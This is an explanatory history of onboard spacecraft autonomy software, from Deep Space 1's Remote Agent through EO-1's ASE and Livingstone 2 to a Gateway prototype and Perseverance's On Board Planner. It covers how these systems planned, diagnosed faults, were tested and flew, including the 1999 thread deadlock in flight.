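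The executive's quickest response to a failure was to retry the command or use another method from its own library, where engineers could write several procedures for the same goal and state when each applied. If that didn't work, it requested a repair from Livingstone, which returned one action at a time and checked the result before returning the next. Meanwhile, the rest of the plan continued if the planner had allowed enough slack.

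If no repair worked, or the repair took too long, the executive abandoned the plan. It put the craft into a stable standby state, reported to the planner what no longer worked and waited for a new plan. Unlike in safe mode, the conventional flight software detected no problem, and Remote Agent resumed work by itself when the new plan arrived. But standby stopped every activity, including those the fault had not affected. Muscettola and colleagues point out that if the executive abandoned a plan during a comet encounter, the mission would lose all the encounter's science, because the comet would be out of sight before the planner had finished a new one.

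A repair could also disrupt other equipment. On Deep Space 1, a single electronics board controlled the mechanism that swivelled the engine and the one that turned the solar panels. Switching the board off and on might restore contact with the engine's mechanism, but it would interrupt control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues use this example to explain why the executive passed Livingstone the conditions a repair had to preserve, instead of requesting the nearest fix.

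### Testing before the flight

Software that makes its own plans can behave in far more ways than a test team can try. The most realistic test equipment was also the scarcest, since other Deep Space 1 teams needed it and it ran only in real time. On one such machine, the Hotbench, the Remote Agent team managed ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore built a pyramid, with a great many tests on cheap simulators at the bottom and a few on spare flight hardware at the top. Bernard and colleagues give these figures:

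| Test platform | What it used | Fastest speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The team's own simulators | 35 times real time | 269 of the planner, on each of six releases |
| Babybed | The team's own simulators | 7 times real time | More than 300, on each of six releases |
| Papabed | Flight-type processor and the project's simulators | Real time | 10 |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, on each of two releases |
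| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware | Real time | 2 |

The testing approach relied on Remote Agent exchanging the same kinds of message with every platform, so a response to a stuck valve that worked on the Babybed testbed should also work on the spacecraft. That inference is reasonable for the logic of a diagnosis, but much less so for errors that depend on exact timing.

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. A second account, by Bernard and colleagues, lists 580 formal problem reports over two years, some of them requests or reminders, and a third, by NASA Ames researchers, gives 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. Nayak and colleagues say developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may explain part of the difference.

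From January 1999, bug fixes needed approval from a board of senior team members, which reviewed each proposed change line by line. The board received 66 requests and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Every fix altered software that had already passed its tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them, so the board often preferred to fly with a known bug and arrange the experiment so that the bug would not matter.

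The planner caused the most concern. In March 1999 the project ruled that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because that would affect the camera's temperature, and must not run the engine for more than 12 hours, because the craft was due to fly past an asteroid in July. The team compressed its six-day scenario into two days. With less slack between activities, the planner had to undo its choices more often, and it sometimes ran out of time trying combinations that could not work.

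The earlier tests had also missed this because they were designed for turns of at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour. And although the tests covered every pair of values for the planner's inputs, one of the failures depended on three values at once.

The spacecraft might need a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days, which was too many to test. The team identified 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests exposed two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team wrote a contingency procedure for that case and did not change the planner.

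Most of this testing targeted the models, which described the spacecraft. The team chose scenarios to exercise these models and expected the same scenarios to test the underlying general-purpose programs as well. Bernard and colleagues later called this strategy reasonable for code that had been in use for years, but not for newer code.

### One command to turn it off

The ground team or the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. The command worked through the Remote Agent Experiment manager, a small program in the conventional flight software that had been on board since launch. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through this manager. On receiving the command, the manager cut off these messages and then stopped Remote Agent, so the shutdown did not depend on any response from the agent.

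The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than the conventional fault protection did. Fault protection stepped in only if Remote Agent had not dealt with a fault in time. It then terminated the agent and handled the fault in the usual way.

With this arrangement, Nayak and colleagues saw only two ways Remote Agent could endanger the craft. It could use up memory, computing time or radio capacity, or it could issue a harmful command. To test the first, they ran a script that deliberately consumed those resources. For the second, engineers from each subsystem read the commands from the normal scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules, the written limits on how people may operate the craft. That review could cover only the commands that came up in the tests. According to Nayak and colleagues, the manager's tight control over the agent was important in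 persuading the project that ground controllers could easily regain control of the craft.

### The first run

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May. On 6 May an unrelated problem put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. To save time, it let the team skip a 12-hour warm-up that used a plan from the ground and go straight to the two-day scenario. Bernard and colleagues read this decision as strong evidence of the project's confidence, although the shortage of time would explain much of it.

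At 11:04 Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the run had begun. Almost as soon as the planner started on its first plan, a graph alarmed the team by showing that it was undoing far more choices than it had in a ground test the day before. Everyone believed the conditions were the same. The plan came out correct, and the team later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

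Bernard and colleagues count this as an unplanned demonstration that the planner could cope with late changes. At first, even its builders could not tell whether its unfamiliar behaviour was a fault, and Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of people who distrust autonomous software.

The plan was to turn the camera off after it took a round of pictures. The team had arranged to feed the software false readings showing the camera's power switch stuck on. Remote Agent tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck, and abandoned the plan. The planner then made a new plan that left the camera on. The spacecraft turned towards its asteroids, took pictures while out of contact with Earth, and started the ion engine.

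By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team could see that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. Telemetry showed that the agent was still running but had stopped executing its plan. The team sent the executive individual commands to collect more information, then ended the run. Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives.

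### How two threads came to wait for each other

By late that afternoon the engineers had found the cause, an error in the executive. The executive consisted of many threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor and signal each other when something happens. Two of these threads depended on each other's signals. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reproduces the faulty code, which was a few lines long.

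One thread ran in a loop, and on each pass it checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived since the previous pass. If the counter had not changed, the thread slept until the next signal. When it woke, it recorded the new count and signaled the other thread, which needed that signal to continue.

The error was that a thread could be interrupted between checking the counter and going to sleep. Suppose the thread checks the counter and finds nothing new, but before it goes to sleep, the processor switches to the other thread, which sends its signal and then waits for a reply. The signal raises the counter, but the first thread has already checked it, so it goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already come. The other thread is waiting for a reply that only the sleeping thread can send, so neither ever runs again, which programmers call a deadlock. The remedy is to put both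 the check and the step of going to sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads may not interrupt.

The gap was so short that the deadlock never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. According to Havelund and colleagues, it also did not occur in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. It appeared in flight in less than a day. The order in which threads run is very sensitive to what else the computer is doing, so a low failure rate on the ground was weak evidence of a low rate in flight.

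Livingstone could not have diagnosed this failure because its model described switches, valves, sensors and other hardware, but not the executive's threads. McHale, who covered the experiment for the trade press, quotes Muscettola as saying that Remote Agent had shown its power by providing a list of possible reasons for the bug. Bernard and colleagues, however, report that people found the cause with the help of detailed telemetry and the executive's low-level commands.

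### The second run

The team wrote a fix for the code and, overnight, a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. Designing the scenario and testing it with the fix took about ten hours. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but declined to send the fix to the spacecraft, because it considered the fix insufficiently tested and judged from the ground tests that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours.

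The second reason is weaker than the first, because the same ground tests had shown no sign of the deadlock before it happened. But a repeat would have had small consequences, because the team had prepared a procedure that would meet most of the objectives even if the executive froze again, and ground controllers could still turn the agent off. A hasty change to the executive could have introduced an error that nobody had seen.

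The second run began on the morning of Friday 21 May and went well until the ion engine was due to start. A message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost between the flight software and the manager that passed messages to Remote Agent. Without the confirmation, the executive stopped the start-up procedure, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response. From then on, Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong.

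When they wrote their report, Bernard and colleagues had not found out why the message vanished. They had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending each reading periodically would have corrected the record, but they had decided this was outside the experiment's scope. The wrong record did no harm this time, and the agent continued with the rest of the scenario.

That scenario included three more simulated faults. In one, a sensor appeared to fail, and Remote Agent correctly attributed the fault to the sensor rather than the device it measured. In the last, according to JPL, a thruster appeared to stick in the "off" position, and the agent switched to a different set of thrusters. The team had designed this fault so that Livingstone could narrow it down only to a pair of valves. As with the two valves in series in the earlier example, the same repair would work whichever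 valve had stuck.

Remote Agent diagnosed only simulated faults in flight. JPL counts four over the two runs, with a correct response to each. The team fed it false readings that matched failures already described in its models, such as a switch that sticks on or a valve that sticks closed. The flight showed that the whole chain of diagnosis, repair and replanning worked on a real spacecraft's computer, but it did not test how Livingstone would handle a failure its engineers had not anticipated. The week's two real problems, the deadlock and the lost message, were in software.

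By the end of the second run, Remote Agent had met all of its objectives, which were to demonstrate abilities such as making a plan on board, rejecting a goal it could not achieve and replanning after a failure. It never ran for two days without interruption, but the objectives did not require that.

### What model checking found

The same kind of error had turned up in the executive two years earlier, when Havelund and colleagues examined part of it with the model checker SPIN in April and May 1997. A model checker goes through every order in which a set of threads can run and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, while an ordinary test follows only the order that happens to occur.

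Havelund and colleagues studied the code that stopped tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on, for example, had to lock that condition so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background thread watched for locked conditions that had failed and interrupted the tasks that relied on them. Havelund and colleagues checked whether every task released its locks before it ended and whether every task that relied on a failed condition stopped.

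SPIN found five errors. One could leave a lock in place after its task had ended, three could leave tasks running when they should have stopped, and the fifth only wasted time. One of the three was in a background thread that checked for new signals and went to sleep if it found none. The thread could miss a signal that arrived between the check and the sleep. It was the same mistake as the one that later stopped the executive in flight, and Havelund and colleagues recommended the same remedy, a critical section. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

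The check did not prevent the deadlock because programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended, in a different part of the executive. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, and the researchers were not asked to cover the whole program and lacked the resources to do so. They had spent some 12 working weeks translating about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code into a 500-line model, which SPIN then searched in at most 20 seconds.

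After the flight, the Remote Agent team challenged the same group to find the bug without being told where it was. The group received the source code on Friday 21 May and set itself a deadline of Monday. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who were not told what looked suspicious, built a simplified version in Java. They found the deadlock by Sunday by running this version through Java PathFinder, a tool the group had developed after the first study to translate Java programs into SPIN's language.

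The group knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and people on both sides of the exercise recognised the pattern from 1997. The group then used model checking to demonstrate the suspected error within a weekend. Without that suspicion, finding the error would have meant modelling much more of the code, which would have taken roughly as much effort as the first study.

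Bernard and colleagues concluded that the general-purpose programs are worth checking thoroughly, because they stay the same while the models change, and several missions can share the expense. But the team was already rewriting the planner and Livingstone in C++ and intended to rewrite the executive in C, so a thorough check of the 1999 code would have needed repeating before the next mission could rely on the software.

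## Earth Observing One and the Gateway prototype

Livingstone 2, the C++ version of Livingstone, flew in 2004 on NASA's Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite. It joined JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), software that was already choosing and scheduling some of the satellite's pictures. ASE became the standard system for operating EO-1 for the rest of the satellite's life, but Livingstone 2 was only used experimentally.

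### From a hot pixel to a new plan

NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new instruments for photographing land. One of them, Hyperion, recorded a strip of ground about 7.5 km wide in 220 bands of visible and infrared light. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how JPL fitted ASE onto the satellite when it was already in orbit. The software ran on the data recorder's processor, not the main computer, and could use about four million instructions per second, compared with two or three billion on a desktop computer of the time.

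ASE had three parts. Image-analysis programs looked for events such as eruptions, floods and breaking ice. A planner called CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) fitted observations into the schedule. An executive, written in a commercial package called Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), turned the scheduled activities into commands.

On 7 May 2004, according to Cosmos Observatory, EO-1 flew over Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano with a lava lake at its summit. NASA Earth Observatory reports that the software detected the lake's heat in an image and set the camera to take more. Otherwise, it adds, scientists could have taken months to learn that a remote volcano was active.

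Chien and colleagues use Mount Etna to illustrate the steps in such a case. People on the ground send a list of targets, and CASPER schedules images of them. After Hyperion has photographed the volcano, ASE reads part of the image back from the recorder, in only 12 of the 220 bands because the processor can't handle more. Six of those bands are used to check for clouds. The volcano program uses the other six to count unusually hot pixels, and compares the count with that from an earlier image. An eruption typically fills 5 to 30 pixels in a 256 by 1,024 image. If nothing has changed, ASE can discard the image to save the radio time needed to send it. If there is new activity, ASE gives CASPER a new goal to photograph the volcano again.

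CASPER repairs its existing plan, whereas Remote Agent's planner would have built a complete new one. It inserts the new observation and looks for conflicts, places where the plan now breaks a constraint. For example, two activities might together draw more power than the satellite has. CASPER picks one conflict and tries a change that might remove it, such as moving or deleting one of the activities. It repeats this until no conflicts remain.

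Memory was a tighter limit than speed. A week of operations included about 100 observations, which broke down into about 7,800 activities. Holding them all in full detail would have taken 224 megabytes, but CASPER had only 32. It therefore kept the week's plan in outline and filled in the details only about six hours ahead.

CASPER also updated its plan to reflect what the satellite had actually done. The instruments often ran several seconds longer than planned and used more recorder space than expected, so CASPER replaced its predicted value for free space with the measured one.

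People on the ground still did some of the planning. Ground software worked out when the satellite would pass over each target and where it would have to point, and CASPER looked up the results in a table. The operations team also managed the reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the satellite, because EO-1 had three instead of the usual four and the calculation was awkward.

Several layers of software checked for the same dangers. An instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so CASPER scheduled a switch-off with every switch-on. SCL tracked the time and switched the instrument off if CASPER's command didn't come. The satellite's original fault protection would do the same if SCL failed, and the operations team also checked that both commands were present. An error in the planner would usually have meant losing a picture, and an instrument could be lost only if several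 things went wrong.

### Twelve years of routine use

JPL declared ASE fully validated in May 2004, and the mission adopted it as its main operations system that November. EO-1's mission ended in spring 2017, according to JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, so the software was in routine use for more than 12 years.

According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the yearly cost of running the mission fell from $3.6 million in fiscal 2005 to $1.6 million in fiscal 2006, and about half of the saving came from ASE. The time to react to an event fell from several days to several hours. The report also claims a hundredfold increase in "science return" for tracking short-lived events, and estimates a doubling for the satellite's pictures in general. Clouds hide more than half of the Earth's middle latitudes at any moment, and ASE could discard a cloudy picture and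 take another.

The developers reported these numbers themselves. The adoption is better evidence, because NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center managed the satellite and could have gone back to writing sequences by hand.

Some of the speed came from computers on the ground. According to Chien (2005), two other NASA satellites, Terra and Aqua, passed over islands in a volcanic region four times a day. Software at Goddard, using methods developed at the University of Hawaii, found hot spots in their data within hours, and another program turned each alert into a request to EO-1's ground system. SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake* reports that the first warning of a later eruption, which opened a fissure three kilometres long, came from another satellite in this network. A loop that runs through ground computers can be fast enough near Earth, but a spacecraft at Jupiter's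 moon Io would have to detect an eruption itself.

### Livingstone 2 on the same satellite

Livingstone 2 monitored two cameras, Hyperion and the Advanced Land Imager, and the data recorder. *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and Christa, describes the original model, which had 12 components, including lens covers, power switches and the sensors that report a cover's position.

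The software sent its diagnoses to Goddard but could not act on them. NASA Ames Research Center's *Livingstone on Earth Observing One (EO-1)* (2004) said that ASE would use the diagnoses to decide what to do next "in follow-up flights".

The team ran 17 scenarios, two without faults and 15 with one fault each. They simulated each fault by altering a sensor reading while the satellite ran its usual imaging routine. Hayden and colleagues report that 16 of the 17 scenarios succeeded in flight. The standard was fairly lenient, at least in the early tests, because a diagnosis passed if its list of possible explanations included the simulated fault and every other explanation listed also fitted the readings.

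Livingstone 2 could track more than one explanation for a fault, unlike the version on Deep Space 1, which followed a single explanation. One scenario involved the Advanced Land Imager's cover, which has one sensor that detects when it is fully open and another that detects when it is fully closed. The team made the "open" sensor read "not fully open" throughout. When ASE opened the cover, Livingstone 2 proposed that either the sensor had failed or the cover had stuck partway. Later ASE closed the cover, and the other sensor reported that it was fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so Livingstone 2 dropped that explanation and kept the correct one, that the sensor had failed. The version on Deep Space 1 might have settled on the stuck cover.

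In another scenario the cover stayed still because its power supply had failed, and Livingstone 2 identified the supply, not the cover, as the fault. EO-1's conventional fault protection could not make this distinction. Each of its monitors generally checked one reading against limits, so a single power failure could make the operators' display "light up like a Christmas tree". But the monitors were easy to write and inspect, and operators could switch them off individually. They switched one off when they needed to turn the satellite towards the Sun with its covers open, a manoeuvre that the monitor would have blocked and that is safe only in the Earth's shadow.

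Livingstone 2's mistakes were mostly about timing. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* (Hayden, Sweet and colleagues) describes a fault that it missed in ground tests. ASE commanded an electronic gate to open for data, then commanded it to close before any reading had arrived to confirm the opening. The gate had never opened, but because its final closed state matched Livingstone 2's prediction, Livingstone 2 reported no fault. The team predicted that the same scenario would fail in flight.

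The software also ran without planted faults for long stretches, totaling at least 143 days, and raised two false alarms. The first came when the satellite took a picture while still sending data to the ground. Livingstone 2 detected the recorder's change of state but not the command that caused it. The second came when the overloaded processor delivered a command to Livingstone 2 about a third of a second after the data showing its effect, so a camera mechanism seemed to have switched on without a command. Hayden and colleagues' table of results appears to place this alarm at the end of a 55-day run that their conclusion describes as free of false positives.

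By one account, Livingstone 2 behaved correctly given the information it received. That is fair to the reasoning engine, but acting on the alarm could still have caused problems for a spacecraft.

No real fault occurred in the monitored equipment during the 143 days. Livingstone therefore flew twice without ever diagnosing a real hardware failure.

### Why only the planner became routine

The follow-up flights never happened. James Kurien, who with Nayak had designed Livingstone 2's method of tracking past states, later investigated why. Kurien and R-Moreno reported in *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008) that no project had adopted the technology in operations. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010), they wrote that they knew of no spacecraft project that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis system either. Their testimony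 is unusually strong because both had worked on flying Livingstone and had good reason to want a different answer.

One method estimates how much a perfect onboard diagnosis and recovery system would have added to a mission that has already flown, which sets an upper limit on the value of a real system. Its developers applied it to the Mars Exploration Rover mission and concluded that their expectations had rested on incorrect assumptions.

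Pujari and colleagues' averages for safe mode give a rough version of the same calculation. A perfect engine that instantly repaired every fault that triggered safe mode would save about 56 hours in every 245 days, or just under 1% of mission time. CASPER, by contrast, was useful on every working day.

The average doesn't reflect the cases that Livingstone's designers cared about most, such as braking into orbit. But those cases take up very few hours of a mission, and the engine would have to be right during them after years with almost no real faults to diagnose.

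Building the model takes work before launch, whether or not anything ever breaks. The fullest account of that work is *The NASA Integrated Vehicle Health Management technology experiment for X-37* (Schwabacher, Samuels and Brownston, 2002), which describes a Livingstone model that NASA Ames prepared for an unpiloted spaceplane. The modelling team had only limited contact with the engineers who understood the vehicle, and the design kept changing. They had no simulation data to check the diagnoses against, so they wrote 28 scenarios by hand. The software gave what the team believed were the right answers, but nobody at Boeing, which was building the vehicle, confirmed them. The method didn't suit some equipment, such as the motors that move the X-37's control surfaces, which take up a continuous range of positions. The team relied on the vehicle's own sensors to detect whether those motors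 worked. Funding ran out in February 2002, before anyone had tried to combine the software with the vehicle.

EO-1 was an easier case, because its design had stopped changing and its engineers had years of experience with it. Even so, Hayden, Sweet and Christa say that gathering knowledge is usually the slowest part of making a model. European engineers had run into the same problem much earlier. *Practical Model-Based Diagnosis with Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* reports that the satellite maker Matra Marconi Space began a diagnosis project in 1987 and found its first model-based attempts unsatisfactory, especially because acquiring knowledge took so much effort. The company then turned to a mixture of fault trees, causal knowledge and partial models, and in 1994 it installed a pre-operational version in a satellite control centre to advise people there.

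Modelling effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because CASPER needs a model too. JPL kept CASPER's model small, with only a handful of resources to track. It described how a healthy satellite works, which the operations team already knew from years of writing sequences, and each day's plan tested it again. A diagnostic model, by contrast, has to describe failures its developers may never have seen.

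An engine that can infer what no sensor measures is most useful on a craft with few sensors, but its answers there are less exact. Most of the EO-1 fault scenarios ended with more than one explanation, typically that either a part or its sensor had failed. As the thruster example showed, an ambiguous diagnosis may be good enough if one repair covers every possibility. But EO-1 had almost no backup equipment, so there was rarely a repair to choose. The satellite is therefore a poor test of how useful diagnosis is, and the lack of any benefit there shouldn't count for much against the method.

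Risk probably mattered more. CASPER worked above a fault-protection system that could overrule it. A diagnosis engine that could make repairs would take over part of that system's job, and a false alarm could lead it to shut down healthy equipment. The X-37 team had accepted from the start that Livingstone would only monitor the vehicle. Demand for the software also differed. JPL's validation report says the project paid several science teams to help develop ASE, expecting them to promote it to their colleagues. ASE gave scientists more images of volcanoes. Livingstone's natural customers were operations engineers, who already had a working safe mode.

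Supporters of onboard diagnosis reply that safe mode works only while someone can intervene to recover the spacecraft. Stottler and Finnigan (2025), describing their own product in *Modular AI for Faults*, argue that human intervention becomes infeasible as missions go further from Earth, and that a fault can disable a system within seconds. The argument from distance is good, but the argument from speed is weaker because ordinary limit checks also act within seconds, while Livingstone 2 on EO-1 had to wait 8 to 40 seconds for readings to arrive on its heavily loaded processor.

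Hayden and colleagues argue instead that handwritten monitors become unmanageable as spacecraft grow. EO-1's engineers had the resources to write only some of the monitors they wanted. A single model would avoid much of the duplicated work, though they concede that nobody had yet shown this with Livingstone 2 on a very large system.

Rare faults and a working safe mode seem to explain most of the difference, with the cost of the model as the deciding factor. If so, diagnosis should be easier to justify on a spacecraft that is complicated, far away and expected to keep people alive.

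### An engine burn that fails early or late

NASA planned Gateway as a small station near the Moon that would house up to four people for 30 days and operate on its own when empty. In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, Aaseng, Do and colleagues describe a prototype of the Vehicle System Manager, software to run the station. The prototype combines planning, execution and fault management, as Remote Agent did. Aaseng and colleagues note that ASE's planner had no fault management before Livingstone 2 was added.

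The Gateway prototype uses TEAMS, a commercial program that handles only discrete quantities, instead of Livingstone. An earlier demonstration of the Vehicle System Manager used HyDE, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). NASA Ames developed this engine after Livingstone 2, and it can handle both continuous and discrete quantities.

TEAMS uses a table with a row for each possible fault and a column for each test. A mark means that the test would reveal that fault. When a test passes, TEAMS rules out every fault marked in that test's column. For example, if a pump has stopped turning but the tests of its power supply and power switch both pass, TEAMS rules out faults in those two parts, which leaves only the pump's own machinery as a possible cause.

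A second program then works out how the fault affects what the spacecraft can do, since a part can fail without disabling the function it supports. In the prototype's model, Gateway's main engine has two independent control paths, each with a power switch and a controller card. If one path fails, the engine still runs but has no backup, and if both fail, it is unusable.

The test case is a planned burn to change the station's orbit. The main engine can complete it in 4 minutes, or a set of weaker engines can do it in 60 minutes if the main engine is unavailable. The weaker engines need heating from 90 minutes before ignition, so the plan always includes this heating, whether or not the station ends up needing those engines. The main engine's heaters switch off 20 minutes before ignition.

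When a fault appears, a supervising program first assumes that it is temporary and has the executive try a repair, such as opening and closing a power switch. After three failed attempts it treats the fault as permanent. It also waits for the reports to settle, because two temporary faults at once can look like the loss of the engine. What it does next depends on what has failed and when:

| Fault | Effect | Response |
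|---|---|---|
| A power switch opens and then recloses | None that lasts | Keep the plan |
| One controller card fails for good | Main engine has no backup path | Keep the plan |
| Both cards fail, more than 20 minutes before ignition | Main engine lost | Use the weaker engines and cancel the heater switch-off |
| Both cards fail in the last 20 minutes | Main engine lost, with its heaters already off | Use the weaker engines and extend the heater activity to suit the longer burn |

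The longer burn affects the rest of the day's schedule. The burn has to fall within a "thermal excursion", which can last at most two hours and must be at least ten hours from the next one. Because the burn now ends 56 minutes later, the earliest the next excursion can start is also 56 minutes later. Two of the three experiments planned for after the burn need that second excursion. Ideally, one of those two would also take place while a large antenna on Earth is in view, and before another of the experiments.

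The planner treats this as an optimisation problem, with equations for the time limits and a score for each preference. In Aaseng and colleagues' example, the users cared more about the order of the experiments than about the antenna. The planner kept the order, moved the first experiment outside the antenna's window and dropped the transmission that depended on it.

The prototype produced a correct plan in all seven scenarios, but the scenarios left out some of the hardest parts of the problem. The main engine always failed before ignition, never during the burn, and the weaker engines never failed. The planner adjusted a plan that people had already prepared. Most importantly, Aaseng and colleagues built the model so that the tests always pointed to a single fault, whereas most fault scenarios on EO-1 had left at least two explanations. They acknowledge that writing a recovery for every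 possible set of suspects would be a formidable task, and suggest choosing recoveries by which ability has been lost, much as Livingstone chose repairs in 1996.

Other projects have integrated their components more loosely. MEXEC combines a planner and an executive, and its developers evaluated it on ASTERIA, a small satellite mission, for possible use in deep space. According to Aaseng and colleagues, its only link with fault management was that the current plan was stopped and cleared when a fault occurred.

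Onboard image analysis has advanced much more than fault recovery. *Orbital Recon* (2025) reports a NASA test of a technique called Dynamic Targeting, in which a satellite for the first time looked ahead along its orbit and analysed the images on board to help it collect more useful data. EO-1 could react only to ground it had already photographed. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, reports that spacecraft in orbit usually respond to a fault by isolating the suspect component, switching to a known safe configuration and waiting for people on the ground to check.

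## Perseverance's On Board Planner, 2023 to 2026

CASPER ran EO-1's schedule for 12 years. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes the other planners that had flown by 2023 as technology demonstrations. The next planner to enter routine use was the On Board Planner on NASA's Perseverance rover, a much more complicated and valuable machine than EO-1. JPL had been developing the planner since 2016. Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021 and followed fixed sequences until 5 October 2023, when the mission began using the planner to schedule the rover's activities.

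### What fixed plans left unused

Under the old method, a master sequence woke the rover, put it to sleep and ran its heaters at set times. It also started a separate sequence for each activity.

Planners added extra time to these sequences, as on Curiosity, to guard against overruns. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that an activity that ran long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, and that the team then had to work out where the plan had stopped. Planners chose durations long enough to keep such failures to fewer than one plan in a hundred.

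As a result, most activities finished early. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, reports that activities in the 2016 study of Curiosity's campaigns under-ran by 28% on average. Gaines, Chien and colleagues give the study's result as "more than 20%".

Waiting also uses energy. Even when idle, Perseverance draws more power awake than its generator supplies, so it naps several times a sol to recharge its battery. The generator runs on heat from decaying plutonium, and its output falls every year. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists this decline among the arguments the planner's developers made to the mission's scientists, some of whom needed convincing that the change was worth the effort.

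### Building a schedule

The team now sends the rover a plan file, which replaces the master sequence and lists up to 100 activities. Each activity has a priority, an expected duration and a range of times when it may run. The file can also contain conditions, such as a minimum battery charge or a requirement that certain pictures wait until the drive has finished.

The planner considers activities one at a time, starting with the highest priority. For each activity, it takes all the start times the team permits and removes those that would not work. It identifies them using timelines, each of which is a forecast of a single resource or state over the whole schedule. For example, the peak power timeline adds up the watts that activities already in the schedule will draw at each moment, and the planner removes any start time that would push the total over the limit.

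The battery is harder to forecast because its charge depends on what happened earlier. An extra hour awake at noon leaves less charge at every later moment, so the planner has to check the rest of the schedule as well as that hour. It starts from the flight software's estimate of the charge, then forecasts how the charge will fall while the rover is awake and recover while it sleeps.

In *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, Gaines (2025), who led work on the software, calls heating by far its most complicated part. Motors and some instruments must be warm before the rover can use them, and heaters must keep them warm until the activity ends. Preheating takes longer in the cold morning than later in the day, and two activities that use the same part of the rover can share one preheat. To simplify the problem, the planner divides the day into short blocks (10 minutes in Parjan and Gaines's description)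 and assumes the temperature is constant within each block.

The planner places the activity if it can fit in the heating and keep the rover awake when necessary, and otherwise leaves the activity out. Either way, it then moves on to the next activity, and it never moves or deletes one it has already placed. This is a greedy search, which takes an acceptable option at each step without checking how it will affect later steps.

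### Starting early and starting late

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also triggers a new schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per sol, with an average of about 16.

Each run of the planner takes several seconds, and the rover keeps working during that time. If the planner chose a start time only two seconds away, that moment would have passed before the schedule was ready. It therefore sets aside the next stretch of time as a commit window, in which it may not schedule new activities to start. Activities already due to start in that window go ahead under a second program, the plan controller.

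The plan controller serves as the executive. About once a second, it checks whether the next activity can start by confirming that earlier activities have finished, the resources are free and the hardware is warm. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller moves that activity earlier. If an activity is not ready at its scheduled time, the controller delays it. If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the planner makes a new schedule. The controller also compares actual temperatures with the forecast and heats a part for longer if it is colder than expected.

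JPL separated the two programs because they need different shares of the processor. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz, and about 90 programs share it. The controller has to respond within a couple of seconds, so it has a high priority. A scheduling run at that priority could hold up other important programs for tens of seconds. At a very low priority, constant interruptions would slow scheduling and require a longer commit window. The rover would then lose many of the short gaps the planner was meant to recover.

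JPL settled on a middle priority for scheduling, above the software that finds a path during drives, and limited how often it could run. This works because the controller can handle most timing changes with small adjustments instead of a new schedule.

The developers also tried predicting how long each scheduling run would take, so that they could vary the commit window. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the benefit did not justify the extra code and testing, and the planner flew with a fixed window.

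### A drive that ends early

In a hypothetical example, a rover wakes at 11:00 with its battery at 85% and uses 10 percentage points of charge for each hour it is awake. It must drive for two hours and then photograph its new surroundings for half an hour. The cameras are on a mast that needs 20 minutes of heating before use. An optional 15-minute movie of dust devils uses the same cameras, has a lower priority and must end by 13:30.

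A fixed sequence would leave a 30-minute margin after the drive and a 15-minute margin after the pictures. The planner's first schedule has no such margins. The drive ends at 13:00 and the pictures end at 13:30, which leaves no room for the movie.

The drive ends at 12:20, 40 minutes early. With a fixed sequence, the rover would still wait until 13:30 to take its pictures, but with the planner, the early finish triggers a new schedule. If the commit window is one minute, heating can start at 12:21, so the new schedule has the pictures at 12:41 and the movie at 13:11. The day is warmer than forecast, and the mast is ready after 15 minutes. The plan controller therefore moves the pictures forward to 12:36, and later the movie to 13:06.

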